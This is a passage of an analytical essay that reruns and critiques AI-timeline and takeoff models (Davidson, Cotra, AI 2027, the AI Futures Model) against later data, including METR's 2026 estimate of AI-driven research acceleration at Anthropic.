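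METR has since begun to test that kind of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast progress that is getting harder to measure. Their November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, AI models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No one has yet run GPT-4 or its predecessors on tasks like these. They would almost certainly score zero, so the new series will have to start in about 2026.

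## The 2020 and 2023 compute models rerun with later data

Since the compute-anchored models of 2020 and 2023 were published, researchers have measured several of the inputs their authors had to guess. A modeller can keep an old model's equations, replace one input at a time with its measured value, and see how far the predicted date moves. If one replacement moves the date a long way, that input probably caused much of the error. If the date is still wrong after every input has been corrected, the error comes from the model's structure.

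Full automation hasn't happened, so nobody can yet say which predicted date is right. Rerunning a model with later data can still show which inputs the date depends on, but only for inputs that someone has measured separately. Adjusting an unmeasured input until the output looks sensible doesn't test the model.

### Davidson's scale of automation

Cotra's model has a single milestone, while Davidson's takeoff model has a scale from AI that can do none of people's work to AI that can do all of it. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* presents Davidson's model as combining Cotra's framework with economists' earlier models of automation.

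Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) measures automation by the share of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. This includes a plumber's decision about how to fix a leak, but not the work with the wrench. AI can "readily" perform a task if adapting the work to AI would be profitable and an organisation that made the change a priority could complete it within a year.

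Davidson assumed that training an AI capable of full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Training one that can do 20% of tasks takes 10³² FLOP, four orders of magnitude less, and training one that can do 1% takes 10³⁰. In the model, the feedback loop strengthens as effective compute rises through this range, and investment speeds up once AI can do about 6% of the economy's tasks.

With these inputs, full automation arrives around 2040. Alexander gives 2043 for the same model, which is probably a median over many runs with varied inputs. In a summary of the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave about even odds that AI would go from 20% to 100% of tasks in under three years.

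### Crox's 2025 rerun

Epoch AI built a web version of the model, announced in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, that lets anyone change the inputs. John Crox (2025) used it in *Takeoff speeds update* to replace two groups of inputs.

The first group was the growth rates. In Davidson's settings, training compute grew about 1.9-fold a year, because world output grew 3%, the share of it spent on computing grew 19%, and the share of computing used for training AI grew 55%. Algorithms improved about 1.25-fold a year and hardware improved slightly, so effective compute grew about 2.5-fold. By Epoch AI's later estimates, training compute grew four- to fivefold a year and algorithms improved threefold, so effective compute grew about 12-fold. In orders of magnitude per year, which the date depends on, this is 2.7 times faster (1.08 instead of 0.40), although Crox describes it as scaling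 five times faster.

Even this replacement involved some tuning. Davidson's model calculates algorithmic progress from the growth of research effort, with each doubling of effort giving 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Crox worked backwards from threefold progress, raising the growth of effort from 18% a year to 140%, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. The higher figure is at least plausible, because it is close to the growth in spending on compute.

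Second, Crox replaced the compute requirement. He estimated that companies could use the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He put the effective compute of these systems at about 10²⁷ FLOP, partly by inferring their size from their prices. Davidson's scale then gives about 2 × 10³² FLOP for full automation, almost four orders of magnitude less than the original figure.

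| Requirement for full automation | Growth of 2.5-fold a year | Growth of about 12-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 2040 | Late 2034 |
| 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2032 | Late 2028 |

The requirement accounts for more of the eleven-year change than the growth rates do, whichever is updated first. Crox attributes about half of the change to the growth rates. That holds if the growth rates are updated first, since they then account for five years. If the requirement is updated first, it accounts for eight years and the growth rates for only three.

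The growth rate would matter much more without the feedback loop. Going from 10²⁷ to 10³⁶ FLOP would then take about 23 years at 2.5-fold growth a year and 8 years at 12-fold, a difference of 15 years instead of the five in Davidson's model. The difference is smaller in the model because rising investment and AI's own research partly offset slow growth.

Crox's headline date is about 2030, not late 2028. He doubted that compute could keep growing at the same pace once a leading company had to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so he modelled three scenarios in spreadsheets. In the central scenario, compute growth slows from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year by 2029, and full automation comes in 2027 or 2028. An aggressive scenario without a slowdown gives 2026, and a conservative one gives 2035. The mean is 2030.

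### Why Alexander's growth rates differ

Alexander drew on Crox's work for *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his review of Cotra's model, but his growth rates differ from Crox's. The table splits both sets of rates into compute and algorithms. Each assumed compute figure is the total divided by its algorithmic part.

| Yearly growth | Assumed compute | Assumed algorithms | Assumed total | Measured compute | Measured algorithms | Measured total |
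|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crox | 2.0 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 4 to 5 | 3 | About 12 |
| Alexander | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 |

The measured totals differ because Alexander and Crox estimate growth in compute differently. Alexander multiplies separate estimates for spending, prices and the length of training runs. Crox uses Epoch AI's direct estimate of training compute, and notes that Epoch's figures for spending and hardware do not multiply to the same number.

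The assumed totals are harder to reconcile, but the growth rate in both models depends on the years covered. Cotra expected spending to rise steeply until 2025 and then double every two years. Multiplied together, her trends after 2025 give growth of about 2.6-fold a year, close to Crox's 2.5. Davidson's model caps training's share of computing at 10%, so growth in training compute drops to about 25% a year after 2029.

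Alexander attributes most of the shortfall to algorithmic progress, which Cotra and Davidson expected to be about 30% a year but which turned out to be 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall in his figures and a little over half in Crox's.

### Would faster growth have been enough?

In Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model, Epoch AI's growth rates alone give late 2034. He reached 2030 only after also lowering the requirement, which Epoch AI had not measured. Alexander is therefore wrong to write that Crox got 2030 by recalculating the model with Epoch AI's numbers.

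The claim holds up better for Cotra's model, which has no feedback loop. Alexander says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought her forecast very close to current expectations. One test uses the equation for her medium-horizon anchor, the estimate based on a brain-sized network with feedback within hours or days. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute requirement threefold each year, the requirement falls from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 to about 10³² in 2025. That is 5.5 orders of magnitude more than the 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP Cotra expected developers to afford that year. With her own trends for spending and prices, the gap shrinks by 0.75 orders of magnitude a year and closes in 2032.

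| Growth rates | No limit on algorithmic gains | Cotra's limit on algorithmic gains |
|---|---|---|
| All Cotra's | 2042 | 2043 |
| Measured algorithmic progress, otherwise Cotra's | 2032 | 2043 |
| All measured, by Alexander's figures | 2030 | 2034 |

The right-hand column counts against Alexander's claim. Cotra assumed that better algorithms could lower the compute requirement at most 1,000-fold over the century. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they reach that limit in 2026, and after that only cheaper compute or more spending can help. Correcting the algorithmic rate while keeping her limit therefore leaves the date at 2043. The 2034 date in the bottom row would require a single training run costing about $4 trillion. If Cotra's limit on spending also applies, the date returns to the early 2040s.

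These calculations use one anchor, and Cotra's full model includes smaller requirements that faster growth would reach sooner. But the calculations show that a modeller in 2020 had to get at least two things right about algorithms: how fast they would improve and how far they could improve. Both are inputs, so this doesn't count against the model's structure, but it does mean that blaming a single mistake is too simple.

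### How Cotra chose her algorithmic rate

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the model's three other main components. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's image recognition study, which found a halving time of 16 months. They also showed that the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months for 21 years. Paul Christiano told her that Grace's earlier study of six fields was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra then lengthened these times to between 2 and 3.5 years, to allow for slower progress on a task that no system can yet do. She expected many readers to disagree with the size of the adjustment.

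The adjustment caused only a small part of the error. If Cotra had kept the 16-month rate and set no limit on total gains, the medium-horizon date would have been 2039 instead of 2042. Most of the error came from the image recognition figure, which implies a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, while Epoch AI later estimated threefold for language models. Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet's accuracy had become an easy target, and that progress on hard targets can be ten times faster.

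Investment is another possible explanation. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, which announced the study, limited its conclusion to AI tasks that had recently attracted heavy investment. It reported that algorithms had improved more than hardware on those tasks, with a 44-fold gain over a period in which Moore's law would have given 11-fold. Language models attracted far more investment after 2020 than image recognition had before, so faster progress would not be surprising.

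A reader in 2020 could have found a hint of the faster rate in Hernandez and Brown's study, where the 61-fold gain in translation works out to about 3.9-fold a year. Someone who expected transformative AI to come from language models could have used that figure, though it comes from comparing only two systems. The threefold rate is also uncertain, since part of the measured gain may come from better data or from inventions that help mainly at large scale.

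### Critics of the fixed rate

Two critics had questioned Cotra's estimated rate of algorithmic progress before Epoch AI's figures showed how far off it was. One of them, the blogger nostalgebraist, mainly objected that her forecast depended on Moore's law continuing, but added that readers who distrusted her algorithmic forecast should be even more sceptical. Alexander thinks this objection was right in spirit, since a complicated model did depend on one or two rough guesses. But nostalgebraist was warning that the forecast was uncertain and did not predict faster progress.

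Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, got the direction right. He thought the compute requirement halved every 1.3 to 1.6 years, because Transformers seemed to improve faster than vision models and Cotra's method left out some kinds of software progress. His version of Cotra's model had a median of about 2036 instead of 2052.

Little of that change came from the algorithmic rate. As in Crox's rerun, the training requirement had a larger effect than the growth rate. Hobbhahn's range is equivalent to a 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold improvement a year, which on a logarithmic scale is only about a fifth of the way from Cotra's medium-horizon rate to the later estimate. He assumed that a transformative AI would need about a third of the brain's computation, while Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's computation. In her formula, this lowers the training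 requirement about 500-fold, equivalent to six years of progress at her growth rates.

Hobbhahn also expected slower hardware progress than Cotra did. This was the only one of his main corrections that pushed the date later, and he withdrew it in 2023 because he had measured chips at a numerical precision that AI developers had largely stopped using. By then his median for human-level AI was 2030 or earlier.

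His other complaint was that Cotra's trends had fixed values instead of probability distributions. Alexander suggests that distributions might have shown how much depended on the rate of algorithmic progress. They would have helped somewhat. Christiano's range of 13 to 36 months gives medium-horizon dates from 2037 to 2045 if algorithmic gains have no limit, and an analyst would have noticed that eight-year spread. But a distribution would have included 2030 only if it extended well beyond the evidence Cotra cited.

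### The requirement Crox worked backwards

Crox's growth rates come mostly from measurements, but nobody has measured how much compute full automation needs. He inferred it from what AI could already do:

requirement = effective compute of current AI × remaining gap to full automation

The first term is an estimate that others can check. The second depends on the 2.5% figure and on the shape of Davidson's scale.

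Crox admits the 2.5% is hard to ground in data. He cites tests by METR in which the best models of late 2024 scored about as well on research engineering as people who worked for four hours. Epoch AI had also interviewed AI researchers, who expected their work to be automated mainly through software engineering. As a rough check, he guesses that researchers might pay about $500 a month for AI help with their core tasks, which is a little over 1% of a $500,000 salary.

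The exact percentage matters less than the width of the gap between it and full automation. On Davidson's scale, going from 0% to 5% automation takes only a fourfold increase in effective compute, or about seven months of growth at 12-fold a year, while each extra order of magnitude in the gap adds about 11 months. Crox's conservative scenario assumes that 2024 systems could do 1% of research tasks and widens the gap between 1% and full automation from six orders of magnitude to eight. The requirement then rises to 10³⁵ FLOP, most of the way back to Davidson's figure.

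The evidence from 2024 counts against Davidson's original inputs. With those inputs, AI needs about 10³⁰ FLOP to do even 1% of tasks, so systems at 10²⁷ should have been nearly useless for research. But this evidence can't determine both the compute required for full automation and the gap between that and the compute required for 1%. Crox kept the gap at six orders of magnitude and lowered the requirement. Keeping the requirement at 10³⁶ and widening the gap to nine would fit 1% automation in 2024 equally well and put full automation years later.

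The late-2028 date is therefore partly a result of tuning. Its agreement with current opinion is also weak support, because other forecasters have shortened their timelines in response to the same AI systems. A second measurement of automation, taken when AI had ten or a hundred times more effective compute, would be better evidence because it would show how wide the gap is.

### Was the structure sound?

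Alexander concludes that the structure of Cotra's model held up, since progress did come from growing compute and steadily better algorithms. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this, noting that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much recent progress came instead from letting models work longer on each problem, and neither Cotra nor Davidson had a separate variable for that. A commenter replied that this gave about two years of progress at almost no cost but cannot go on for long, because the extra running time soon costs more than hiring people.

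The disagreement is hard to settle because a defender can count the new method as algorithmic progress. Crox does something like this when he suggests that reasoning models might raise the rate of algorithmic progress from threefold a year to tenfold. A defender can fit almost any discovery that speeds up AI into the equation this way after the fact, and so can always attribute faster progress than expected to a wrong input. It would be stronger evidence against the equation if effective compute kept growing quickly and AI stopped improving, which has not happened.

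The post also compares Cotra's method to estimating the number of car dealerships in the United States by multiplying rough guesses. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two, in random directions, typically give an answer off by a factor of less than five. The method works much less well when one of the guesses is a growth rate. Using yearly progress of 1.3-fold instead of threefold produces an error of a little over twofold after one year, but more than 4,000-fold after ten. Alexander adds that Cotra's smaller errors were all in the same direction as the large one, so they did not cancel out.

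Some of the predictions in Crox's scenarios can now be checked. In the aggressive scenario, AI solves nearly all the benchmarks that existed in 2024, including FrontierMath, by about the end of 2025, and automates all tasks by the end of 2026. The best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was only 40%, and full automation has not arrived. In the central scenario, the leading systems of 2027 train in data centres that cost about $10 billion to build. Crox has since agreed that the actual data centres will very likely cost more.

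## Takeoff models checked against the past

Rerunning takeoff models such as Davidson's with later data can correct their growth rates and compute requirements, but it hardly tests their feedback loop, because AI contributed almost nothing to its own development until the mid-2020s.

### A term that was close to zero

Reduced to one equation, such a model is

pace of AI progress = pace with human researchers alone × (1 + f)

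where f is the extra speed that AI adds, which grows as AI improves. When f is close to zero, the equation becomes ordinary trend extrapolation. Two takeoff models with the same underlying trend then give the same results for the past, however much they disagree about f.

Six people at or close to the AI Futures Project have guessed how much past systems sped up AI research. Their pooled estimates imply an f of 0.0008 for GPT-3 in 2020 and 0.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. If f grew steadily between those dates, it doubled about every 8.4 months, and over almost five years it added

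0.09 × 8.4 / ln 2 = 1.1 months of progress

That is generous, since it assumes that all AI progress sped up as much as the research did. On METR's trend, where the time horizon doubles every seven months, this speedup makes the horizon about 11% longer. That difference is too small to detect, because the estimate for a single model can easily be off by a factor of two.

The same term, f, soon dominates a forecast. If f kept doubling every 8.4 months, it would add about 13 years of progress in the five years after February 2025. A model without it would fit the past just as well but forecast much less progress.

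Past data can still rule out some versions of the feedback term, f. If f does not shrink towards zero when the model is run backwards, the model contains an error. A critic found an error of this kind in the best-known recent model.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of the models behind it forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of this model extends the trend in METR's 80%-reliability time horizons until they reach the length each forecaster thought sufficient for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, chose ten years, and another author chose six weeks.

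The authors gave a probability of about 45% to a curve that rises faster than an exponential. It starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This total never exceeds 45 months, however large n is, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, it would reach only about six working weeks by then.

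The horizon can be infinite because a task's length is defined as the time it takes people. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the curve must eventually rise faster than an exponential. Another argument for this is that skills such as planning and noticing mistakes carry over from one long task to another, which would make going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks easier than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. Neither argument shows that the curve was already bending in 2025, or that each doubling takes 10% less time rather than 3%. The feedback from AI research comes on top of this curve.

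### Running it backwards

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. One objection was that the starting time horizon hardly affects the forecast. If AI began with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would need 36 more doublings, but by the formula above it would reach six weeks in 45 months instead of 29. A reader who made this change in the model's code found that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

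The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. Extended back 36 doublings, their curve has a first doubling of 16 years and reaches an infinite horizon after 163 years. This answers the nanosecond example, but the date when the horizon becomes infinite still depends on only two numbers, the current doubling time and the percentage by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The original model fixed that percentage at 10%, with no uncertainty. At 15%, the horizon would become infinite after 30 months instead of 45.

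The other main objection was that the model fitted the past badly. In the published code, f did not disappear. Running the model backwards, titotal found that it made AI progress in early 2025 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the authors had put AI's contribution at 3% to 30%. The cause was a formula for the speed of research when AI is a fraction p of the way to a superhuman coder:

- in the code: speed = 1.1^(1−p) × 8.5^p
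- as intended: speed = 1 + 0.1^(1−p) × 7.5^p

Both interpolations give a research speed multiplier of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end. Halfway between, the first gives 3.06 and the second 1.87. Half that interval before the start, the first gives 0.40, as if AI assistants had cut research speed by more than half, while the second gives 1.01.

The error also changed which curve fitted the historical time horizons. METR estimates GPT-3's 80% horizon at about 2 seconds. The table shows the model run back to GPT-3 with roughly the authors' median settings, under which AI speeds up only half of progress.

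| Curve | GPT-3's horizon, code as published | GPT-3's horizon, error corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 second | 0.1 seconds |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 10 seconds | 4 seconds |

The exponential fits better until the error is corrected, and then the faster curve does, so the fit is weak evidence for either curve. The modelers say the improvement was largely luck, since they had not run the model backwards before publishing it. They also give little weight to horizons from before GPT-3.5, which come from METR's separate set of very short tasks.

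Correcting the formula pushed back the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. Other corrections and improvements, many prompted by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 in total. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors paid each critic $500 and disputed most of titotal's other points.

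They agreed with one criticism that fixing bugs could not resolve. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three parameters, and the curves were hard to tell apart over the years with data. By 2030, one reaches an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the new one, which forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The new model uses time horizons only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The modellers first simulate progress with human researchers alone, which turns METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute. They then extend this trend to the time horizon they think an Automated Coder needs and find the corresponding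 effective compute.

An S-shaped curve then gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each lower level. The resulting coding labour, the compute available for experiments and "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) together determine research effort. The efficiency of the software, S, grows as

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

where β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. A higher S raises effective compute, which closes the feedback loop. If β is zero, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate permanently. The AI 2027 model had assumed this without its authors noticing. If β is positive, the growth rate falls back unless research effort keeps rising.

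Past data supply the time-horizon trend, the growth of compute and staff, and an estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste, based on how fast it has passed through the human range on other measures. Three other inputs are guesses: the horizon that an Automated Coder needs, how much easier each doubling of that horizon is than the last, and how much AI already speeds up coding.

They did use the past to limit one of these guesses. Their median estimate is that each doubling of the time horizon takes 0.92 times as much effective compute as the last, and they rejected 0.7 partly because it fitted past horizons badly. In the arithmetic behind the table, without any feedback, a factor of 0.7 gives GPT-3 a horizon of 43 seconds, while 0.92 gives about 3 seconds, close to METR's figure of 2. So a hindcast can help constrain the shape of the time-horizon curve, even though it can't constrain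 f much.

With median settings, the new model puts the superhuman coder at December 2031, five years later than the old model did with its faster-than-exponential curve. Weaker feedback before that milestone accounts for about two of the five years, the largest share, and it is also the term about which the past offers the least evidence. Including experiment compute accounts for about one more year, slower growth in compute and staff for another year, and other revised settings for the rest. The authors say that these changes to the model moved their views more than new evidence about AI did.

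Whitfill and colleagues, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), instead treat compute as the main driver of progress. They plotted OpenAI's total research compute from 2018 to 2025 beside the time horizons of its models, and on a logarithmic scale both were roughly straight lines with nearly the same slope. In their theory, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If the growth rate of compute halved, a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

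The AI Futures Model can fit the same history and still predict that AI research will speed up after compute growth slows. Two straight lines are not enough to show which model is right, because compute, staff and algorithms all grew steadily over those years. Whitfill and colleagues also had to guess which chips OpenAI used, how heavily it used them and what it paid.

### How 2025 compared with the scenario

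Since past data provide so little evidence about feedback, forecasts published in advance are especially valuable. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75% as of July 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%.

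The result depends on the averaging method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66% in the first grading, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% from the same data. Accuracy also varied widely between predictions. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

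For time horizons, the score depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario. But the authors had promoted the scenario with a graph whose curve did not come from the model and contained a separate error, and progress was at 66% of that curve's pace. In a short hindcast, Lifland and Kokotajlo find that if they had used the December model in April 2025, the score would have fallen between those two figures, which means the model would have been about right or somewhat too fast. However, its authors built it after seeing most of the year's results.

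The scenario did poorly on feedback itself. AI's contribution to research was behind what the scenario had projected, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was contributing when the scenario began. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the scenario's start. These estimates are guesses, so comparing them hardly tests the scenario.

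By August 2026 the authors preferred to base their forecasts on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months, and a requirement of 20 for an Automated Coder, so the wait is

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

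which leads to May 2028. This avoids asking what a ten-year task is, but it requires a good measurement of uplift. A METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, probably too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported 4. Putting 4 into the formula gives September 2027, and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

### One laboratory speeds up

The first serious measurement of the feedback came in November 2026, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current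 acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their forecasts had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The speed-up was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although most other measures were behind the scenario. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher, which would make human AI researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

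A speed-up of 1.7 requires researchers to work much more than 1.7 times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster they would have to work to double overall progress. Training compute has not sped up, so software has to improve two to three times as fast to make up the difference. Finding better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments is fixed, research output grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by 2² to 3², or 4 to 9 times. She puts the necessary figure at about 10 because the easy ideas are gone after some months. Anthropic's staff informally reported 12, which is encouragingly close, but both numbers are rough, and METR has found that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

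The 1.9 is uncertain too. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. With METR's 80% share, 1.4 would mean that AI made progress about 1.3 times as fast, and 1.1 would mean less than 1.1 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check the 80% share on which the new forecasts depend.

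To update their model, Lifland and colleagues kept its equations and selected the simulation runs in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. The median is later among runs that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. A simpler extrapolation of AI's research taste gives July or September 2027.

Selecting runs this way is a reasonable quick response to surprising data, but it relies on the model's most extreme settings. A result with a probability of under 4% may also mean the equations are wrong. The authors looked for the cause in both the settings and the structure but reached no firm conclusion. Several simple extrapolations point to between late 2027 and mid-2028, which gives the new dates some support, though they draw on many of the same reports from Anthropic.

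### Data that would test the feedback

Now that f is no longer close to zero, researchers can start to measure it. The most useful evidence would show whether the speed-up keeps growing. Suppose AI's contribution really was 0.2 in May 2026 and 0.7 in November. If it grew by the same factor over the next six months, it would reach 2.5 in May 2027, and progress would be 3.5 times as fast as with human researchers alone. If the increase was a one-time gain, for example from a new training method, progress would stay at about 1.7 times the human-only speed. Even an estimate as rough as METR's could probably distinguish these two cases. A result in between would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either weak feedback or strong feedback partly offset by ideas getting harder to find.

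To separate feedback from ordinary growth, METR or a similar organization would need several years of records from each company, including training compute, experiment compute, number of researchers, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Comparisons between companies would help most. If two developers expanded their compute and staff at similar rates but one had much better AI for its researchers, a model with feedback predicts that this company would pull ahead, while a model driven by compute alone predicts that it would not.

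Controlled trials would provide a separate estimate of uplift. A company could randomly assign research projects to teams using its latest AI or a year-old model, then compare how much each project improved training efficiency. Kokotajlo has said he would rather extrapolate from high-quality uplift studies, repeated every six months, than from time horizons. Such trials would have to cover choosing experiments as well as coding, since the takeoff models assume that research taste drives progress once AI has automated coding.

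Forecasters can also make the next hindcast easier by keeping dated copies of their code and settings. The August 2026 forecast already included a probability for the November speed-up, so nobody has to reconstruct it. A version saved in December 2026, with its predictions for each developer's progress in 2027, would be the first takeoff model researchers could test over a period when the feedback was large enough to matter.
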